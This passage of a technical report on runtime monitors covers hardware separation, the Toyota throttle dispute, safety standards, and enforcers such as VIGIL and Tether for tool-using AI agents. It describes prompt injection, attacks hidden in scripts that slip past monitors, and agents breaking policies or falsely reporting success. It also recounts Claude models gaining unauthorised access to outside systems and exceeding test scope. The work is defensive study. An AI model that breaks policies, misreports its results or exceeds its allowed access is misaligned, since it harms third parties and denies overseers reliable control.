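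The calculation also holds only if somebody notices when the monitor fails. Suppose it fails silently and technicians test it only every 1,000 hours. On average, there is about a 5% chance that it is already not working when the planner fails. That is as bad as a β of 5%, even though the failures are independent. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows each unit that the other is still running.

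### System-Level Simplex

In the Simplex designs described earlier, a simple fallback takes over from a complex controller. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out that proving the fallback's program correct does not protect it from errors in the operating system, the processor or the software between them. Their design puts the trusted part in dedicated hardware and leaves the complex controller on an ordinary processor. The dedicated circuit has no operating system to crash and no other programs to compete with. If the processor freezes, the circuit can carry on with the fallback.

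The researchers tried the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that stays upright only while a controller keeps moving its base. This is a demanding test because doing nothing is unsafe. The design withstood faults injected into the software controller and the operating system. The tests did not cover processor faults, so the argument that it would survive those rests on how it is designed.

Bak and colleagues' second example was a cardiac pacemaker, which also can't respond to a fault by switching off. They compared the safety guarantees of their design with those of an earlier pacemaker by reasoning about the two designs, without injecting faults.

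Circuits, like programs, can contain design errors. In the case study *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture* (2009), Bak used model checking to help write and verify the decision logic, then generated the circuit description from the result.

### Degrees of separation

A dedicated circuit is one of several ways to separate a monitor from its component. Each arrangement in the table is assumed to keep the protections of those above it.

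| Arrangement | Additional faults covered | What can still disable both | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | A crash of the planner's program, and most stray writes to memory | Overload, operating system, processor, clock, power, sensors | Almost none |
| Protected partition, with reserved memory and processor time | Overload, and a crash of the planner's own operating system | The partitioning software, processor, clock, power, sensors | Processor time that stands idle, and the work of verifying the partitioning software |
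| Separate core on the same chip | A fault confined to the planner's core | Shared memory and wiring on the chip, overheating, clock, power, sensors | A core, and care over shared memory |
| Separate chip with its own clock | Failure of the planner's whole processor or its clock | Power, sensors, damage to the circuit board | A chip, wiring and communication delays |
| Separately powered unit with its own sensors | Loss of the main power supply, and many sensor faults | Fire, flooding or radiation, a shared mistake in the rules, the connection to the brakes | Weight, power, money, and deciding what to do when the sensors disagree |

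(An AI agent that works through software tools has no brakes or sensors of this kind, but a sandbox, a restricted environment for running its commands, does a job similar to a partition's.)

A monitor for Rule 1 needs so little computing power that a cheap second chip can run it. The wiring and extra sensors usually cost more than the processor. According to *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, limits on weight, heat and power often lead designers to put parts that differ in their importance to safety on one platform. A plant robot can probably carry a second unit, but a small drone may not.

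Extra units also cause extra stops. If two units each fail once in 10,000 hours and either failure stops the robot, the robot stops about once in 5,000 hours.

A system can use less hardware by creating the fallback processor only when it is needed. In *Leveraging the Partial Reconfiguration Capability of FPGAs for Processor-Based Fail-Operational Systems*, Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues use a chip that combines ordinary processor cores with an FPGA, the reconfigurable circuit described earlier. Two cores run the same program in lockstep, with the hardware comparing their results at every step. If the results differ, a management unit cuts both cores off from the attached devices and loads a simpler processor into the FPGA. Until then, that part of the FPGA is free for other work.

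In the tests, an example with 32 kilobytes of memory dealt with a fault within 0.82 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels less than 2 millimetres in that time. Without a fault, the example used less than 46% of the FPGA resources of a comparable design with a permanent fallback. But Dörr and colleagues triggered only lockstep errors, and they assume that the chip's internal connections and external interfaces are dependable. A power failure would still disable everything. Lockstep also can't detect a planner's bad decision, because both cores compute the same decision.

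*An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes two units that can each take over essential work from the other. In one example with a 4-millisecond control cycle, the system detected a failed unit, started the fallback on the other unit and restored its stored values within 5 milliseconds.

### Monitors in programmable hardware

Hardware monitors have a practical advantage when engineers can't change the component. *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools* (Rozier, 2017) gives the example of autopilots on commercial aircraft. Certification rules, trade secrets or export controls stop outsiders from adding monitoring code to an autopilot, so a monitor has to work from signals it can read from outside the autopilot. It must also fit the aircraft's limits on power, weight, size and cost.

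An FPGA suits this job because the monitor's rules become a circuit that reads incoming signals in parallel. The small, low-power RTLola monitor on DLR's helicopter, described earlier, is one example. R2U2, a tool Rozier helped develop, can also turn temporal-logic rules into an FPGA monitor, and it leaves the aircraft's own software unchanged.

A hardware observer can also watch a software monitor. *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, by Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, starts from a program called the Safety Kernel, which decides how ambitious a vehicle's behavior may be. For example, it might let a car follow others more closely only while the distance sensor's validity score is above 70. The Safety Kernel has to finish each round of checks on time, and a fault could make it late.

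The proposed observer is a circuit connected to the computer's system bus, the shared wiring that carries instructions and data. It starts a countdown when the address of the Safety Kernel's first instruction appears on the bus and stops it when the address of the last one appears. If the count reaches zero first, the observer reports a violation. A second counter checks that the program doesn't receive more messages per round than its designers allowed for. The observer needs no added code and doesn't slow the software.

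However, the observer is not fully separate. The countdown falls by one at each tick of the system clock, so if that clock runs at half speed, the program and the countdown both take twice as long, and the observer would report that everything was on time. Casimiro and colleagues measured the speed of the Safety Kernel on two platforms, but only discussed the feasibility of adding the observer.

### The dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle

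The 2002 Toyota Camry introduced an electronic throttle in place of the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the valve that controls air flow to the engine. After drivers complained of unintended acceleration, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. The throttle already had a monitor on its own processor, and the later dispute was partly about what that monitor could detect.

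NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) focuses on the 2005 Camry. In that car, a main processor calculated the throttle opening, and a second processor, the Sub-CPU, monitored it. Each had its own oscillator (the source of its clock signal) and its own watchdog timer, and the two exchanged heartbeats. The throttle motor could run only when both processors were working. If either reset, hardware disabled the motor and springs returned the valve to near idle.

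NASA also identified five fail-safe modes, from limited pedal control to engine shutdown. One cut the fuel above 2,500 revolutions per minute if either of the two pedal sensors indicated that the driver's foot was off the pedal.

The investigators could think of two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without leaving a trouble code. Two precise electrical faults could together imitate a real press of the pedal. Alternatively, the main processor could malfunction so selectively that it opened the throttle while still running the fuel injection and ignition, resetting the watchdog and exchanging normal messages with the Sub-CPU. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to such a malfunction and found none.

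NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that Toyota drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof did not mean the electronics couldn't cause them. US transportation secretary Ray LaHood left out that caveat when he said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

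The question came up again in an Oklahoma court in October 2013. In 2007, a 76-year-old driver had left a freeway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), a reposted news report. She was seriously injured and her passenger died. Toyota blamed the driver, while the plaintiffs blamed the throttle.

Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* presents the findings of the plaintiffs' software team, which had access to Toyota's code for about 18 months. The main processor ran 24 programs called tasks. One of them, known in court as Task X, turned the pedal position into a throttle command. According to Barr, all five fail-safe modes also ran in Task X, so if it stopped, the driver lost control of the throttle and the car lost its fail-safes at the same time. A different task kept driving the throttle motor, using the last command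 or a corrupted one.

This would explain how a malfunction could be as selective as the one NASA had looked for. Fuel and ignition had their own tasks, so they could keep working without Task X. The watchdog could miss the failure because a timer routine kept resetting it even when other tasks had died. In Barr's list of what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped, the watchdog reset the computer in one case, and in 15 cases at least one vehicle test detected nothing.

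Engineers also deliberately stopped Task X in test cars. In one test, with the cruise control set to 68 mph (109 km/h), the car went above 90 mph (145 km/h), and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

The Sub-CPU did have one check that could help, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) describes from the trial materials. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had died, the Sub-CPU detected an inconsistency, closed the throttle to idle about 0.2 seconds later and stalled the engine about 3 seconds after that. But according to Barr, if the driver was already braking when Task X died, the check worked only once the driver had fully released the brake. Few people would do that in a car that was speeding up. Toyota's expert called the check a designed fail-safe, but Barr disagreed because it relied on the driver to act first.

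The plaintiffs' experts had seen more than NASA had. Barr reports that NASA was wrongly told that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, and that NASA never received the Sub-CPU's code. Toyota didn't have that code either; its supplier, Denso, had written it. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) lists Toyota's failure to check the code among the errors that Barr and Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, described in court.

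The jury's verdict against Toyota doesn't establish that Task X stopped in the crashed car. Barr thought it more likely than not that it had, but acknowledged that nobody could identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. The case for it included skid marks about 150 feet (46 metres) long, which Koopman (2014) took to imply that the throttle was open while the driver braked. The vehicle tests show what happens if Task X stops, but not how often it stops in ordinary driving.

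The evidence about the Sub-CPU's design is stronger than the evidence about the crash, because NASA and Barr described the design similarly but disagreed about the likely cause of the accelerations. The Sub-CPU didn't repeat the main processor's calculations or run its own diagnostics on the raw sensor values, so it couldn't independently determine what the driver wanted. Barr proposed that it reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. Toyota had left out this check, the most useful one for the separate chip, although it would have needed no new hardware. The Sub-CPU already had the necessary signals, memory and processing time.

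### What IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 ask for

The two main standards in this area require designers to demonstrate independence, but they don't require a second computer. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, a system that combines safety functions with other functions is treated as entirely safety-related unless the designers can show that a failure of the other functions can't cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. For programs on the same computer, designers have to consider separation in space, so that one program can't alter another's data, and in time, so that one can't use up the processor time another needs.

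For the inspection robot, this is a strong argument for running the monitor on separate hardware. If the planner and the monitor share a computer and the engineers can't show that they are independent, the planner's neural network has to meet the same requirements as the monitor, and nobody knows how to demonstrate that it does.

An annex to IEC 61508 also offers a scoring method for estimating β, which gives designers credit for measures such as physical separation and different technologies. For a pair of units, the result lies between 0.5% and 5% for the computing parts and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators. The earlier calculation used 5%, the worst value for computing parts. Even at 0.5%, a joint failure is about 50 times as likely as it would be if the units failed independently.

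The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, distinguishes two conditions. "Freedom from interference" means that a failure in one element can't spread to another and break a safety requirement. "Independence" also rules out common causes of failure, such as a fault in a shared power supply. A protected partition may provide freedom from interference without providing independence.

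The distinction matters when designers divide a safety requirement between a component and its monitor. For a requirement at the strictest level, ASIL D, they may hold the monitor to ASIL D and the component only to ordinary quality management. If they do, they have to analyse shared failures and show that the two are sufficiently independent. The 2005 Camry predates ISO 26262, whose first edition appeared in 2011.

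### What separate hardware does not protect against

Two computers with separate power supplies will make the same mistake if they work from the same wrong information. Suppose the plant restricts cell 9 but nobody updates the list. The planner drives in and the monitor finds no restriction, although neither machine has malfunctioned. A second monitor would help only if someone had prepared its list separately.

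Separate sensors can also fail together. The Camry's pedal had two position sensors whose signals differed by a fixed 0.8 volts so that the computer could detect a fault that connected them. In a pedal from a customer's car, NASA found that a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from tin-plated metal, had connected the two signals. The whisker's electrical resistance kept the signals from becoming identical, and whether the computer detected the fault depended on what the driver did.

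If this fault appeared while the car was off and the driver started it with the pedal partly pressed, the computer recorded no trouble code. Pressing the pedal slowly then produced a jerky response that could reach full throttle, and braking did not override it. Pressing it quickly triggered the fail-safe. Releasing the pedal closed the throttle in every test, so the whisker alone didn't make the car accelerate with the pedal released. But it weakened a protection that relied on comparing two sensors, and a specific second fault could in theory have then caused that acceleration.

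Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail in the same way. On the inspection robot, steam could confuse both a camera and a laser scanner, while a bumper switch would still work. The switch detects an obstacle only on contact, so it can limit damage but can't enforce Rule 2 (the robot can always stop before the nearest obstacle).

The monitor also needs a way to act. If its only route to the brakes runs through the planner's computer and that computer crashes, the monitor can't stop the robot even when it correctly detects a problem. In the Camry, the dependency ran the other way, because the pedal signals passed through converters in the Sub-CPU before they reached the main processor. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* recommends keeping remote control as a backup for an autonomous robot. It treats the radio or cable link as part of the system, so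 developers must show that the link is adequately safe too.

A direct wire from the monitor to the spring-loaded brakes avoids most of this, because a cut wire stops the robot. The wire can still fail dangerously if a short circuit supplies the "keep going" voltage permanently. A signal that has to keep changing, such as a steady series of pulses, is harder for a short circuit to reproduce. The brakes can also wear out, which a monitor can detect only if it measures how quickly the robot slows down. For the most dangerous cells, the white paper advises keeping any existing physical barriers, at least at first, as a last line of defence in case both the software and hardware safety systems fail.

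## Runtime enforcement for AI agents that use software tools

An AI agent here means a language model connected to software tools, such as a command line, an email account or an airline's booking system. The model only produces text. When that text includes a request to use a tool (a tool call), an ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. All tool calls pass through this program, so an enforcer can be placed there. The model takes the place of the robot's planner, the tool calls and their effects make up the trace, and the enforcer decides on each call before the program executes it.

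Enforcement is in some ways easier for software agents than for robots. A file doesn't move while a check runs, so the check can take several seconds, and rejecting a call usually leaves everything unchanged. The enforcer can also return a reason for the rejection, and the model can try something else.

Enforcement is harder in two other respects. First, the effect of a command such as `python cleanup.py` depends on what is in the script, whereas "Enter cell 7" has only one meaning. Second, an attacker can redirect the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the model then follows them. Engineers therefore have to assume that an attacker may control the model, as Lanotte and colleagues assumed of industrial controllers.

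### A rule in the prompt and a rule outside the model

Developers usually put an agent's rules in its prompt, the text instructions given to the model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies how this fails on τ²-bench, a set of test tasks in which an agent handles requests from an airline's customers. The agent receives a policy that says which bookings it may cancel, but the cancellation tool doesn't check the policy and cancels any booking that exists. If the model misapplies the policy, the tool cancels the booking without an error message, and the agent may report success. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of the observed failures were silent in this way.

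In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. When a separate program checked the booking record before every cancellation, the agents handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. Without the program, they did so in at most one run out of 16. Reddy and colleagues argue that stronger prompting couldn't help, because the model's error is about the facts, not the rule. However, a prompt could tell the model to look up the booking first, and they didn't test that.

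In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that companies publish for agents. A skill from the data company Databricks requires the agent to stop immediately if the company's command-line program is missing or older than version 0.292.0. In one test run, the version check didn't give the required result, but the agent ran the commands anyway. The rule was clear and the trace contained everything needed to apply it, but nothing outside the model enforced it.

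### Rules about one call at a time

The simplest enforcers check each tool call when the model proposes it. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might block a payment if the amount is above a limit. Progent uses permission lists that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments.

Such rules work well when the harm is visible in a single call. Li and colleagues tested both tools on runs from AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks in which attackers try to hijack an agent by prompt injection. AgentSpec caught 96.7% of the violations and Progent caught 95.0%.

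The robot's Rule 1 (the robot never enters a restricted cell without prior clearance) shows a limit of this approach. Whether "enter cell 4" is acceptable depends on an earlier event, and many rules for agents have the same form. AgentSpec can express some conditions on earlier events, but it evaluates a rule only when the triggering call occurs, and it doesn't track a particular file or result across steps.

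### Rules about the whole run

VIGIL, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, checks each proposed call against everything the agent has done so far. Their main example is an agent that processes video from a car's dashboard camera. One step estimates how the camera itself moved, and a later step uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. A rule requires the agent to validate such an estimate before using it. In a recorded run, every call looked normal and the final output passed the agent's validation, but the agent had not validated the estimate on which that output was based.

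The rule is Rule 1 with data attached:

for every result x: always (use x → once validate x)

Validating some other result doesn't count, so the enforcer has to keep track of which result each call uses. VIGIL does this in four steps:

1. It converts the tool calls so far into events with a standard form, giving the action, the named arguments, the output and whether the call succeeded.
2. A language model translates the skill's written rules into formal ones. Ordinary code rejects any translation that refers to things absent from the run.
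3. A solver checks the formal rules against the events, including the proposed call.
4. If the call would break a rule, VIGIL blocks it and reports which call and which rule were involved.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 runs, of which 72 broke a rule in the skill's documentation:

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
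| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model that judges the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent flagged so many compliant runs because its lists seldom included every harmless command. The comparison favours VIGIL somewhat, since its developers labelled the runs themselves and selected ones whose documentation stated an enforceable rule. On AgentDojo, where most violations show up in a single call, VIGIL's advantage over AgentSpec was small.

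The check took 0.27 seconds on average, and the language model's translation took another 4 seconds. Developers could save the translated rules and reuse them, which would also let someone read them. Reading them seems worthwhile because translation caused some of the false alarms. For example, one skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

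In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) compile each temporal rule in advance into an automaton of the kind described earlier, which avoids calling a solver at each step. The same automaton can block calls during a run or score a recorded run afterwards. They report accuracy comparable to that of language-model judges, with a far shorter delay per call.

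VIGIL cannot observe what happens inside a script. In one run, the rule required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that did both without the check. VIGIL missed the violation because its trace contained only the call that started the script.

### Running a command before it takes effect

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, tackle this problem by running the command first and deciding afterwards whether its effects may last. Their system, Tether, appeared in November 2026 and works as follows:

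1. The command runs in a sandbox, where any changes to files go into a temporary layer instead of the real disk. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, writes to it or connects to a network.
3. It translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and updates a sensitivity label on each file.
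4. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent. If not, it throws them away. The proxy forwards or drops each network request in the same way.

Suppose a user lets an agent read a confidential inventory, `servers.csv`, for local checks but doesn't want it to leave the computer. The agent may send a status report, `report.txt`, to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It proposes three commands:

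| Step | Command | Label on the report beforehand | Decision | Label on the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | public | allow | public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory into the report | public | allow | sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | sensitive | deny | sensitive |

Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, character for character. A rule that reads only the command must therefore either allow both or deny both. Tether needs just two rules here:

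upload(file) is allowed only if label(file) = public

after copy(a, b), label(b) = label(a)

The label serves the same purpose as the single `seen` bit in Rule 1. If the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, each copy keeps the label, and Tether still denies the upload.

System calls don't show where a program puts the data it reads, so if a program reads file A and then writes file B, Tether assumes that B may contain data from A. This catches more leaks but causes some false alarms. For instance, an agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every secret file on it, and Tether then blocks later actions as if the agent had learned what those files contain.

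The sandbox partly overcomes the limit, described in the discussion of enforceability, that an enforcer can't hold back an action whose result the program needs to continue. Inside the sandbox, a command can use files it has just changed before those changes become permanent. But a command that needs a reply from a website can't continue until the proxy forwards its request, and a forwarded request can't be taken back. Tether therefore has to decide whether to forward the request based on the actions so far.

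*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that tries each call on a copy of a simulated world before committing it. In simulated missions, a planner that ignored the policy usually reached a forbidden state without the enforcer and never with it. After four in five refusals, the agent still finished its task within the rules. A copy of a real company's systems would always leave something out, whereas a copy of a simulated world can be exact.

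Sistla and colleagues also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy they used for testing. One is that data marked secret never enters the text that the model reads, however long the run lasts. The proof starts from Tether's list of actions, so it assumes that Tether has translated the system calls correctly. To test the translation, they generated random chains of file operations and had another AI agent try to get past the system. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps it exposed. The trusted part of the system includes the operating system, the tracing software and the proxy, and is much larger than the 24 rules.

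### What the 100% figure covers

For the main test, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In each run an agent did ordinary software work, and in some it also pursued a harmful side task. The table compares Tether with the automatic, language-model-based check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Benchmark | Check | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
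|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Claude Code's check | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Claude Code's check | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |

Claude Code's check did almost as well on LinuxArena but much worse on the other benchmark. Giving it Tether's policy in writing reduced its false alarms but made it miss more attacks overall. It never detected attacks hidden in scripts.

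The 344 attacks are all "in scope", meaning Tether could trace every step. The test left out runs that the researchers couldn't reproduce, runs that used background processes or databases, and attacks that broke no rule about files or networks. Of the excluded runs that could be replayed, the researchers judged that 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena could be caught only by a monitor that understands the content. A stricter policy can catch many of the rest by banning background processes and database access, but plenty of legitimate software work needs both.

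The researchers also revised their policy after trying it on runs from these benchmarks, so the 100% result partly reflects how well the policy fits the test. Even if the policy caught all of 344 new attacks, its true miss rate could still be nearly 1%.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, which a user might want to know about. Seventeen came from broad searches that opened secret files, and seven from contact with websites that the task hadn't listed. False alarms occurred in 4.7% of harmless runs, so if one run in 1,000 contained an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each real attack. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user in unclear cases, but this would bring back the approval fatigue described earlier.

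### When the trace lacks the facts a rule needs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, asked how well general-purpose rules would do on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. They wrote five rules in first-order temporal logic and checked them with MonPoly, the monitoring tool described earlier. Each rule says that an action of a risky kind needs prior approval:

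always (delete → once approved)

The other four cover payments, sending data out, switching off protections, and changing settings or operating devices. The study, published in October 2026, used AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o as the model. It was entirely offline, so the rules blocked nothing and no agent could react.

At least one rule fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call ahead. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which would still be early enough for an enforcer to block it. Some of the early alarms may have been coincidental, because a rule can fire on a legitimate step of the user's task that happens to come before the attack.

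The logic wasn't to blame for the false alarms. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals at all. Each has a single message from the user, who sets the task and then never speaks again, so the user has no opportunity to approve anything. "Once approved" is therefore always false, and the rule reduces to

never delete

A list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts as the rules. The rules fired so often on harmless runs because ordinary tasks also involve deleting files, paying bills and sending emails.

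Changing the monitoring tool wouldn't have helped either. MonPoly and two other tools flagged the same 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC, each a chain of harmless-looking calls.

None of the three attack collections in the study has real timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with deadlines. In one of these logs, a rule lets the agent export data only if consent was given within the past 24 hours. The same export passes 12 hours after consent and fails 48 hours after.

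The results improved where the trace held useful history. For example, suppose an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money in two separate runs. It pays a supplier whose account appears among the past transactions in one run, and an account that appears only in the text of an email in the other. The calls have the same names in the same order, but a rule can separate the runs by allowing payments only to payees from earlier account records. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this rule fired on 6 of 25 harmless runs, compared with 11 for the general payment rule, but it caught 70.0% of successful attacks instead of 79.2%. Across all the models in the collection, it removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs and added none.

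A rule of this kind relies on the recorded history, and outsiders can write some of what an agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit this to defeat a simple version of the check. In their tests, they prevented this by trusting a detail only if it came in the response to a lookup the agent had actually made, with no loss of detection.

They recommend that future test collections record 12 facts about each event, including the time, the source of the data, the approval it relied on and the state before and after. But extra fields alone won't produce approvals. In τ-bench, an older set of customer-service tasks, users can answer the agent's questions. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs, they gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. Those runs contain no labelled attacks, so they can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

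### Two studies with different results

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues published a study in which they wrote four short programs, each checking the proposed call and the current database against one airline rule. One program blocked cancellations that the policy forbids, and another blocked any change to the number of passengers. If a call failed a check, the tool did not run and the agent received the reason.

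With GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Blocking actions helps the agent finish its work because these tasks count as successful only if the database is correct at the end, and a wrongful cancellation leaves it permanently wrong.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls and was right every time. The check on baggage changes was right in only 2 of 42 cases. The researchers wrote the rules and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so performance on new tasks could be lower. Part of the gain may also have come from the explanations the agent received, which could have steered it towards a permitted solution.

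Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used tasks from the same benchmark in November and found no significant effect. Without gates (checks before each change to the database), 11.1% of all runs contained a change in a task that called for none. The designs differ in ways that matter:

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | Short programs with fixed rules | A language model, GPT-4.1 mini |
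| Evidence for the decision | The proposed call and the current database | A shortened digest of the conversation |
| After a rejection | The call never runs | The call can still run in two of the three versions |
| Main measure | Tasks that end with the correct database | Changes made when none was due |

The two permissive versions don't explain the result, because Im's statistical test compared the strictest version, which did block calls, with having no gates at all. The digest is a likelier explanation, because it kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order, and the order's status appeared at character 950. The gate rejected the change five times because nothing in its digest confirmed the status, and the run ended without the change. Im traced two failures to missing evidence of this kind but didn't measure how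 many others it caused.

The studies agree about the benchmark's retail tasks, where neither found a benefit. The retail tools already block many forbidden changes, and in Im's runs without gates, only 2 of 240 retail episodes contained an unwanted change, compared with 58 of 300 airline episodes. An extra check therefore has few unwanted changes to prevent, and it can still interfere with the task.

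The two studies tested different kinds of gate, so averaging their results would be a mistake. The July study shows that a precise rule with access to the right data can help a lot on tasks where agents often break it. The November study tested a learned checker that had incomplete evidence, so its result is weak evidence about fixed rules. A direct comparison would run both kinds of gate on the same new tasks, with the same information and the same response to a rejection.

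### A boundary that nobody checked

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet.

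The statement about the internet described a boundary that the network configuration was supposed to enforce, but the configuration was wrong. A model that follows its instructions faithfully can still do harm when those instructions misdescribe its surroundings. A proxy that drops every request to an unlisted address would have enforced the boundary whatever the model had been told. The testers could also have checked whether the statement was true by running a short program before each test that tries to reach an outside website and cancels the test if it connects.

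Anthropic found the incidents in its logs, but late. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the company did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An enforced boundary would have contained the effects of those two faults without correcting them.

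In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, the testers deliberately gave the agent internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Blocking the internet wouldn't have suited this test, so an enforcer would have needed a finer rule about which systems the agent could contact and what it could do on them. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

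### Harms that no rule about actions expresses

Some harmful actions look exactly like the work the user requested. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program can add a subtle flaw to it while following every rule about files and networks, because it only opens, changes and saves the right file. Sistla and colleagues say that no formal monitor of this kind can prevent such an attack. They suggest adding a language model to classify the content, but the guarantee then depends on a learned checker being right.

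An agent can also do harm through what it writes. Kekatos and colleagues ran their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that includes privacy leaks, misinformation and dangerous advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they were barely useful for telling the two apart. In the evacuation scenario from the simulated-world study, a medical aircraft's manifest lists "cargo" in the proper field, and only the free text identifies it as ammunition.

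An enforcer that checks tool calls may have nothing to check when the agent's mistake is in what it tells the user. If an airline's agent wrongly tells a customer that a ticket can't be refunded, and the customer gives up, the agent has made no forbidden call and the database is unchanged.
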